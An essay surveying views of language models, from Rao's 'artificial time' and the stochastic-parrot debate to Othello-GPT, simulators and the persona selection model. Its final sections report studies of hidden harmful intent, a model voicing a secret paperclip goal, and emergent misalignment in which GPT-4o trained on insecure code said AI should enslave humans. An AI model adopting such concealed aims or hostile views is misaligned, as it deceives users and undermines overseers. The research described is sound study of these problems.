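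Rao's main example is chess. In 2013, Magnus Carlsen beat Viswanathan Anand, who was 21 years older. Rao suggests that Carlsen was really the older player, because he had grown up with chess programs and absorbed what they had computed. Rao puts Carlsen's effective age at 200 and expects whoever unseats him to have an effective age of 2,000. Players call a team of a person and a machine a "centaur". Rao calls Carlsen a "latent centaur" because his machine had done its computing years before the match.

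Rao says he isn't a chess player and is relying on commentary, and his example is weaker than he thinks. The programs of Carlsen's youth mostly worked like Deep Blue, searching ahead and judging positions by rules that programmers had written. Carlsen may have learned a great deal from them, but they had digested few games. The story fits much better with players who grew up after 2017, who could train against programs that learned the way AlphaGo Zero did.

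Rao expected the same thing to happen to writing. Language models such as GPT-3 had already been trained on more text than he could read in a thousand years. If he connected himself to one in the right way, he would write like a 1,046-year-old instead of a 46-year-old, even allowing for a lot of inefficiency.

He then admits that he made up his numbers for rhetorical effect, and that it isn't clear what being 200 "data years" old would mean. By that point he has given ages of 200 for Carlsen, 2,000 for Carlsen's successor and 1,046 for the writer. Later in the essay he gives more numbers, qualified with "perhaps" or "probably", and he doesn't derive those either.

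Rao's later numbers support his most provocative claim, that human lives are "mostly informationally empty time". He imagines a stable town of 10,000 people over a century. That adds up to a million years of life, but because everyone lives in roughly the same way, he guesses that it contains only about 230 years of distinct experience. By his reckoning, all of human history might contain tens of thousands of years of distinct experience, and the average person adds about five minutes.

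These guesses are inconsistent. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and five minutes from each would make almost a million years. If the total were only tens of thousands of years, the average contribution would be well under a minute. The mismatch shows that Rao had no method for deciding what counts as new.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper that inspired it. Halevy and colleagues warned that throwing away rare events is almost always a bad idea, because much of the web consists of things individually rare but collectively common. One resident of Rao's town may live just like the neighbours and still be the only person who wrote down how to repair a certain pump. Even if Rao is right that the average life adds little, it doesn't follow that anyone can tell in advance which lives to leave out.

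Rao expected models to reproduce human biases at first, because those are in the record, and then to outgrow them by generating their own experience. He thought somebody would soon turn even hiring into a game like Go. That prediction seems far too hasty, because a company can't replay the same hiring decision a million times and never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

### Intelligence as a property of data

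By the end of 2023, Rao had changed his mind. In *A Camera, Not an Engine*, he writes that "artificial time" now seems off, and proposes that intelligence is a hidden property of data that training makes visible. On this view, a model is a kind of camera. A language model reveals intelligence already present in a pile of text too large for anyone to hold in their head, much as the Webb space telescope reveals galaxies that were already there.

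Rao compares "a 7-billion-parameter model" (parameters are, roughly, weights) to "a six-foot tape measure" because, in his view, the number gives the range of datasets the model can usefully measure. He expects other collections of data to contain their own intelligences, and imagines a model trained on sunspot data that people could ask about the next solar flare.

The revision changed Rao's view of what limits AI. In 2021, he expected machines to move beyond the human record. In 2023, he thought models might already be as smart as their training data could make them, or nearly so, and that how engineers digest the data hardly matters beyond a certain point.

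AlphaGo Zero poses a problem for this view. To compare network designs, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on one fixed set of games. Changing the type of layer raised the program's strength by over 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning three games out of four. All four networks learned from the same games, so the difference in strength came from how they processed them. The games themselves existed only because a program had played them. Rao can still say that the intelligence was in the games, but that requires explaining how it got there from random moves.

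### How many years of reading?

Rao's claim about a thousand years of reading is one of the few that anyone can check. Assume that a token averages three-quarters of a word and that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year. That person would read 120,000 words a day, or 43.8 million a year.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Meta trained the more recent Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

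| | Tokens | Words | Years of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 225 billion | about 5,100 |
| A 15-trillion-token model | 15 trillion | 11.25 trillion | about 257,000 |

Rao's made-up figure of a thousand years was too low for GPT-3 by a factor of five. The larger figure is nearly the age of the human species.

This estimate is rough. It counts repeated passages each time they were used in training. Only about half of Llama 3's data was general text, and much of the rest was mathematics and computer code, which nobody reads at 250 words a minute. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, nobody could live long enough to read it all.

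These are years of reading, though, and Rao was writing about lived experience. Text is a record made after the event, and it contains what the writer noticed and thought worth mentioning. A record is enough for many purposes, and historians know a lot about wars they never fought in. But a reader can't try something and see what happens, and a person could read every book about swimming and still be unable to swim. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* summarizes a common criticism along these lines, contrasting children, who learn through physical and social interaction with immediate feedback, with models that depend on patterns in static text.

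AlphaGo Zero resembles the children in that contrast in one important way, because it learned from whether its own moves won. GPT-3's pretraining did not include acting and learning from the results. Rao counts both as artificial time, which hides a difference that Richard Sutton and David Silver later made central to their account of experience.

### What a child does with two years' worth

A model's large age in reading years is partly a measure of how slowly it learns. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Reading 100 million words at the speed above would take 2.3 years. GPT-3 processed 2,250 times as much text, and a 15-trillion-token model processes more than 100,000 times as much.

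The comparison is a little unfair because the models also pick up law, chemistry and dozens of languages from their text, while a 13-year-old mostly doesn't. The BabyLM Challenge tested language on its own by asking researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. On the challenge's tests, the winning models beat Llama 2, which had trained on well over a trillion words. That suggests much of the usual training text isn't needed for grammar. However, *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that the rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could go through it. The best entries also failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

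Seeing what people are talking about probably helps children learn language from fewer words, but it can't be the main explanation, because blind children learn language largely without trouble, as *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes. The way adults talk to children doesn't seem to explain it either. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) tested whether models benefit from training on simple speech before complex speech, the order in which children hear it, and found no special advantage.

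Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, went further and trained small models on transcripts of what individual children had heard at home. In one test, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. A small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, averaged 55% when trained on one family's transcripts and reached 67% when trained on all twenty families'. On basic knowledge of the world, it stayed at 50%. The twenty families supplied only 2.8 million tokens, about what one child might hear in a quiet year, so the result can't show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of speech. But it does suggest that models learn grammar from conversation more easily than they learn facts about the world, which people in the same room seldom need to state.

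The clearest evidence that the learner matters comes from *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Frank treats each time a child hears a word as adding to a total, and the child knows the word when the total reaches a threshold. Using vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, Frank asked whether each hearing adds the same amount as children grow.

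In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to some exponent. If the exponent were 1, doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for the five groups of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. When Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding exponent stayed around 1.

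Frank relied on parents' reports and on how well the model fitted them, so the study doesn't establish why children speed up. Their memory and processing mature, and they also use the words they know to work out new ones. Small GPT-2 models may also be a poor guide to larger systems. Still, these models learned from the kind of speech children hear and did not speed up, which is hard to explain if intelligence is a property of the data. Children's acceleration is also a problem for "artificial time". A three-year-old learns far more from a year of experience than a one-year-old does, so a year is a poor unit for comparing either of them with GPT-3.

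## 2020–2023: Do language models imitate only the form of language?

Children hear words while someone is pointing at a dog or handing them a cup, but GPT-3 was trained only on text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, no matter how much text it is given. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that the argument began as a Twitter dispute in 2018 and that the paper won a prize at the field's main conference. If Bender and Koller are right, a language model imitates how people talk without any understanding of what they are talking about.

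### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. They use "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, the intent concerns an actual window. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, and understanding an expression e means getting from e to the intent i.

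Their thought experiment goes like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation.
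4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say to similar messages. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning, as ELIZA's users did.
5. A bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O can't help. A would now discover the deception, if the bear didn't eat A first.

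Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text, a claim that other people could check.

Bender and Koller propose another test, this one involving the programming language Java. Suppose engineers train a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never show it what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller say that the model could not work out a program's output, because the code alone doesn't contain that information. They mention the objection that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that specify what result another piece should give.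 They answer that a model could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

That answer is weak because the expected result in a unit test is a token like any other. Training penalizes a network for predicting it wrongly, and no developer has to point it out. Ordinary text also contains many records of how things turned out, such as sums with their answers and recipes followed by readers' complaints.

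Bender and Koller also dismiss too quickly the possibility that O might keep producing sensible replies without learning meaning. They say that O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, but it might instead find a general procedure, as a network must to add six-digit numbers it hasn't seen.

The argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, a limit that people who repeat it often forget. Bender and Koller agree that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from signs that a listener had understood. Developers now train the leading systems on images, on human ratings and on whether code passes its tests. Anyone who applies the octopus argument to GPT-6 Astra therefore has to explain why none of this training taught it any meaning.

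### What "stochastic parrot" meant in 2021

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about which forms tend to go together but without any reference to meaning. They also denied that a model's text rests on an intent to communicate, on a model of the world or on any idea of what the reader is thinking. These are three separate claims. Researchers can look for a model of the world inside a network, but it's much less clear what they would look for to find an intent.

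Much of the paper doesn't depend on whether language models understand language. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They argue that text from the web overrepresents the people who write most of it, and that developers should collect only as much as they can document. They also warn that outsiders can get a model to output personal information from its training data, which they note is unrelated to how coherent its text seems. The University of Washington announced the paper under the headline *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (UW News, 2021).

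Some of the warnings about fluent text in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also apply to systems that understand language. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The harm came from a mistake presented without any sign of doubt, which a system that understood Arabic imperfectly could also have made.

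The argument about wasted research depends on the claim that language models only parrot text. Bender and colleagues thought that the models were passing tests of language understanding without understanding language, and that researchers who chased higher scores might be going "down the garden path". If the models were learning something about what the text described, the scores were better evidence of progress than Bender and colleagues thought.

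### How the phrase changed

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to Tyson, in *LLM?*, Bender thinks Altman completely missed the point. Altman had used a claim about how language models differ from people to say that people are no different, which may be why Bender objected so strongly. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) puts the "computational metaphor" at the top of a list of ways in which AI research dehumanizes people.

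Bender has also used the phrase to describe how unreliable models are. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that, in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to asking a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is false, because models can write proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts, and a Magic 8 Ball can't. Bender may mean that training aims at likely text, so any truth in it is a side effect. That is a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model for being correct.

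By 2026 people were using the phrase "stochastic parrot" in so many ways that two of the paper's four authors published clarifications, Bender's as "frequently unasked questions". Salvaggio (2026) mentions both in *🎯🦜*. He is sympathetic to the paper but admits he is unsure what a stochastic parrot is supposed to be. His own version is a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability.

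The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates at least seven claims that people make when they call models "stochastic parrots". These include the claims that models only follow tables of which word comes next, that they can't reason, that they can't update their beliefs, that they have no goals and that they can't be held accountable for what they say. People who disagree about all of these can still use the same slogan, and someone who loses the argument about one can move on to another. The essay is a bit unfair in attributing the claim about tables to Bender and colleagues. As a commenter points out, they knew that newer models were different from the old word-counting programs, and their paper describes the difference.

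### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

If predicting text is like predicting the digits of π, a network predicts best by modeling what the text is about. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks do this.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, a world small enough to check completely. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board, which keep changing.

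The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type network, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It received only the names of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. A copy trained on about 110,000 championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time. To check for memorization, the team trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

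Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. Here, the probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only weighted sums of the internal numbers, and it was wrong more than 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

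A network could contain this information without using it, so the team changed the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), where a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have had no move sequences to rely on.

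The linear probe had failed because it was trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The players alternate, so the pattern that stands for black on one move stands for white on the next. When the researchers trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, the probes were up to 99.6% accurate. They could then flip a disc in the model's record of the board by adding one fixed set of numbers at each layer.

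They also found that the board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game on, the network often arrived at the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so shortcuts may be enough. But editing the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

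### From Othello to English

Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that training on form can't produce a model of anything beyond the form. It also undermines the Java test. A list of Othello moves is a bit like a program whose output is the board. The network learned to run such programs without ever seeing a board, because the state of the board affected which moves came next.

English is a much harder case. A list of moves determines the board exactly, and every game in the training data followed the rules. Text leaves out most of what is going on, and some of it is wrong or dishonest. Researchers also can't write down the true state of the world for a probe to find. Having less data can make probes less accurate, and the best probe on the network trained on championship games was wrong 9.4% of the time. Li and colleagues do cite some direct evidence from language, a study that found an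 arrangement of colour words inside the language model BERT that partly matches how the colours themselves are related.

Bender and Koller could also accept every measurement in the Othello studies and still deny that the network understands anything. The network has had no contact with physical discs, and nothing connects its internal representation of the board to a real board.

### Embers of Autoregression

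Bender and Koller had supported their case with work by the linguist Tom McCoy, who helped show that BERT did worse than chance on a reasoning test designed to make its shortcuts fail. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues published *Embers of Autoregression*, which is still some of the best evidence that a model's origins in text prediction affect its answers. ("Autoregression" here means producing each token from the ones before it.) They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

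One of the tasks was to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet. Decoding an unlikely sentence takes no more skill than decoding a likely one. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

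This result supports the view that language models imitate text, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the error from the training objective before they tested for it. But GPT-4 must have done some decoding rather than only parroting text, because it got 13% of the unlikely sentences right, and the chance of guessing such a sentence is practically zero. It apparently combined an unreliable decoding procedure with a strong bias towards familiar sentences.

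In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before it answers. It did far better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words, and it needed less reasoning to reach such answers. So the additional training had reduced the effect but not removed it. It's unclear how much of the effect remains in the models of late 2026. Users might not notice it, because a model that can write and run its own code can decode the cipher perfectly.

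### Failed predictions and untestable claims

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic had already failed when they presented it in July 2020. That May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, a pure language model in their sense, answered every two-digit addition problem in its test correctly after seeing some worked examples. The commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this a favourite example of what sceptics got wrong, and adds that the sceptics' standards have shifted since.

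The 2021 description has not held up well either. "Haphazardly stitching" is a poor account of how a system could settle two open Erdős problems, or contribute to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The Othello experiments contradicted "no model of the world" as a general statement about networks trained on sequences. Bender and colleagues feared that the field was being led down a garden path, but that path led to these results. Developers did have to add reinforcement learning and tools along the way. The paper's warnings about cost, privacy and undocumented data remain just as serious as models improve.

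The claims about meaning are harder to test, as Bender and Koller's short passage on translation shows. Researchers had begun to build translation programs from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can say the same about any other task, including mathematics, and then no test result will change their mind.

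The remaining dispute is about the word "meaning". Bender and Koller tie meaning to things outside language and to what a speaker intends. Some philosophers hold instead that a word's meaning lies largely in its role, such as which conclusions follow from a sentence that contains it. On that view, a network that uses "seven" correctly in sums and proofs understands most of what there is to understand about "seven". This is more convincing for numbers than for physical objects such as coconuts, but people can also talk about Napoleon without having met him. Bender and Koller can answer that readers understand a book about Napoleon because they learned many other words by seeing and touching things. That is a good answer, but it has less force against a system that has also trained on billions of pictures.

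Salvaggio tries to defend the 2021 definition line by line and finds some lines hard to defend. Bender and colleagues say that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, but much of the web is people doing that. Salvaggio replies that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges and lose the intent behind them: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He finds it hardest to defend the claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human ratings to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader.

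In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose distinguishing real communicative intent from mere control over a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. This is an odd test of what a machine means, because a legislature could change the result without any change to the network, by making companies liable for their chatbots' statements.

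## 2022–2026: Language models as imitators of people and characters

Bender and colleagues had argued that there is no communicative intent behind a language model's text. In 2022, two other writers thought that the network has no intent of its own but can infer what the person who wrote a text was trying to do, and continue the text accordingly. On this view, it imitates people as well as their language. A base model, which has only been pretrained, can continue a sermon, a ransom note or a chemistry exam, so it can produce many characters without being any of them.

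### One network, many authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten of a single author's beliefs. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, which did not identify their authors or indicate that there were different kinds of author.

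The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned to write articles that each reflected one kind of author. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first kind, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a linear probe predicted the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set those activations to their average for the first kind of author, the network wrote as that kind 89% of the time. Because the network's statements depend on which kind of author it is imitating, it makes little sense to ask which of them the network itself believes.

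Real text can give similar results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether the reviewer was pleased, and forcing it to an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. The neuron represented a very simple kind of intent. Larger models still failed to write as one consistent author. A version of GPT-3 continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that she had always made it for the writer as a child.

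The pseudonymous writer janus had given the idea its most influential form three months earlier, in the essay "Simulators". According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about advanced AI in the early 2000s had none to study, so they had to guess what might motivate it. One guess was that it would be an agent, a system that pursues a built-in goal without further instructions.

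GPT-3, by contrast, would write a smuggler's plan for a crime and then, if the story changed sides, the police's plan for the arrest. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens in a world but have no goals. By this analogy, a character's wrong answer doesn't show that the network can't produce the right one, just as a student's failed exam doesn't reveal a flaw in the laws of physics.

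A low test score may reflect the character that the prompt elicited rather than the network's ability, and another prompt may produce a character who does better. A better network doesn't always produce cleverer characters, because it also imitates a bad student more accurately.

### Twenty questions without an object

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) turned this into advice on how to talk about chatbots. They recommended keeping everyday words such as "believes" and "wants", but applying them to the role instead of the network. Suppose a model's training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model names France as the champions. A person who gave this answer would sincerely believe something false, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a well-informed person from 2018.

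They thought that even "actor" was slightly wrong, because an actor studies a part in advance. A model is more like a performer in improvised theatre, and at any moment many characters are compatible with what it has written so far. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions:

1. A person asks the model to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions.
2. The model does not choose an object. It produces each answer to fit the answers before it, and each answer rules out some objects.
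3. The person gives up, and the model names an object that fits everything it has said.
4. The person has the program generate that last reply again. This time the model may name a different object that also fits.

If the model had settled on an object at the start, it would name the same one each time. The physicist John Wheeler had described a "surprise version" of the game for people, and *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) connects that version to how the model plays.

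In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) tested the idea with a stricter game. One player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, that player reports how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but misplaced. In November 2026 they played five games against ChatGPT Voice, which claimed every time to have chosen a number. It contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh answers. At the end it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten.

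So Shanahan and colleagues were right that the model had not chosen anything, but too optimistic about its consistency. Of the 27,216 possible numbers, typically only about five still fit after four answers. A player that hasn't chosen a number has to work out the effect of every earlier answer before giving the next. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a player that does this properly on 95% of turns, and it still contradicted itself in 12% of games. Guessers can't tell a player that always does it properly from one that has chosen a number, because they need 5.92 attempts on average against either.

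In an ordinary chat, only the conversation carries over from one turn to the next, so a number the model never wrote down isn't stored anywhere. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a reply from Google's Gemini 3 that describes this limitation and compares the model's own play to "Schrödinger's Hangman". A person with amnesia who could consult only a transcript would have the same problem. Some newer systems keep hidden reasoning between turns, where a model could write the number.

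For this reason, the game is weaker evidence about characters than it first seems. Nothing in the conversation determines what the object is, but every sentence shows the character. Developers also train the assistant's character into the weights, so regenerating an answer a hundred times mostly produces the same polite helper. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their argument to base models, which fit the description of many characters at once much better than assistants do.

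### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a model that imitates people can become more capable than they are, because predicting what someone will write can require more ability than writing it.

His simplest example is a list in which each line gives a product followed by its two prime factors. A writer can pick 1,009 and 2,003, multiply them and put the result, 2,021,027, first. A network that has read only "2,021,027" must find the factors to predict what comes next. Multiplying is easy, but factoring becomes very hard as the numbers grow, and Yudkowsky didn't expect a GPT model to factor products of large primes. The example shows only that a network can keep reducing its training penalty by becoming more capable than the writer.

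Ordinary text contains many cases like this. The scientists who write the results section of a chemistry paper only have to record what they observed, but a network that predicts the numbers well has to know something about the chemistry. People also spend hours revising a paragraph that the network must predict token by token at a steady pace. The network has to predict people's mistakes too, but it need not be prone to them itself. Similarly, an actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can play you convincingly, even if she wouldn't make those errors herself.

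Yudkowsky concluded that such networks are predictors, not imitators or simulators. Some readers objected that the argument is about the training task, while the conclusion is about the trained networks. The objection seems right, because a task can reward superhuman prediction without any network achieving it. A network that can't factor a number can still lower its penalty a little by spreading probability over plausible primes. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

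The narrower claim is enough to refute the idea that human ability sets a fixed ceiling for language models, and janus had already made much the same point. The network may be able to do more than any character it plays, but users only interact with the characters. A perfect predictor will therefore write a mediocre answer if the most likely author of the next line is a mediocre student.

### The assistant as a character

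Engineers can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant without training it further. They give it a script in which a person talks to a helpful AI and have it write the AI's next line. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic did this with a prompt made of fourteen sample conversations.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, an essay by another pseudonymous writer, pointed out how odd this request was. No such AI existed at the time, so the network had to predict a character whom nobody had ever met. A human character comes with a body, a past and reasons for talking. The assistant had only good manners, and the essay is named after the gap where everything else should have been. The network could fill this gap with robots from science fiction and later with transcripts of ChatGPT. It could also draw on essays by safety researchers about how AI systems will turn against people, and nostalgebraist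 worried that such writing might help to bring about what it warned of.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with almost all of this but doubted that discussing future dangers has a substantial effect. There is now some evidence that it could. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text, and the resulting assistants behaved worse. Descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. But the experiment used more of such text than usual, so it doesn't show how much difference the usual amount makes.

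In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replied that people also choose which character to speak as, for example when they improvise on stage or switch between ways of talking. This is a fair warning against exaggerating the contrast, but people get hungry and tired whichever character they play, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a network.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed these ideas into something closer to a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long post from Anthropic. They hold that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of training a model to give reply *y* to request *x*, they ask what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*. They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character.

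Marks and colleagues cite as evidence a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. This example appears often in its pretraining text, and nothing in its later training would plausibly have taught it to pursue this goal.

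There is also evidence from inside the networks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes directions in a network's internal numbers that correspond to character traits and form early in pretraining. Adding such a direction from an early checkpoint to the finished assistant still strengthens the same trait.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether the base model can recognise changes in the Assistant's character, as it should if the Assistant comes from pretraining. Amram told a small assistant model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should therefore act helpful. The assistant gave ordinary, sensible advice, and Amram removed any suspicious answers. The base model then scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and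 once after a neutral description.

Summed over 30 answers, the comparison's score was higher for the secretly harmful assistant than for an ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked directly which was which, the assistant model that had written the answers was right 36% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 48%. The comparison detected hidden character from ordinary advice without any training examples, but it could not distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship when the assistant wrote only sequences of numbers.

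The persona selection model has more trouble explaining mistakes that no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who writes about a brilliant scientist but thinks that water boils at 50°C, so the scientist shares the mistake. This is plausible, but it means the theory is much better at predicting what an assistant will try to do than whether it will succeed. Astra's errors with flags and bookshelves are not evidence for or against the theory.

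### Training on bad code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reports a result they found by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model a small set of selected questions about other topics, about 20% of its answers were seriously objectionable. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

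In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which depended on what writing the code implied about the writer.

The persona selection model would predict this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is decent, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a decent one to supply a given piece of insecure code. One example cuts the odds to 500 to 1, and after ten the assistant is slightly more likely to be malicious than decent. But if the user asked for insecure code, a decent assistant would be just as likely to supply it, so the odds don't change.

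By the same arithmetic, the network should assign a probability of nearly 1 to the assistant being malicious after 6,000 examples, but most of its answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. Perhaps the examples also fit a sarcastic assistant, or one who is merely careless with code, so training strengthens several characters at once. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating training as only updating on evidence is somewhat too strong.

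Researchers have since looked for the bad character inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four other models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination.

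*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This would explain why bad behaviour returns, but it would also have to explain why the classroom version of the insecure code did so little damage.

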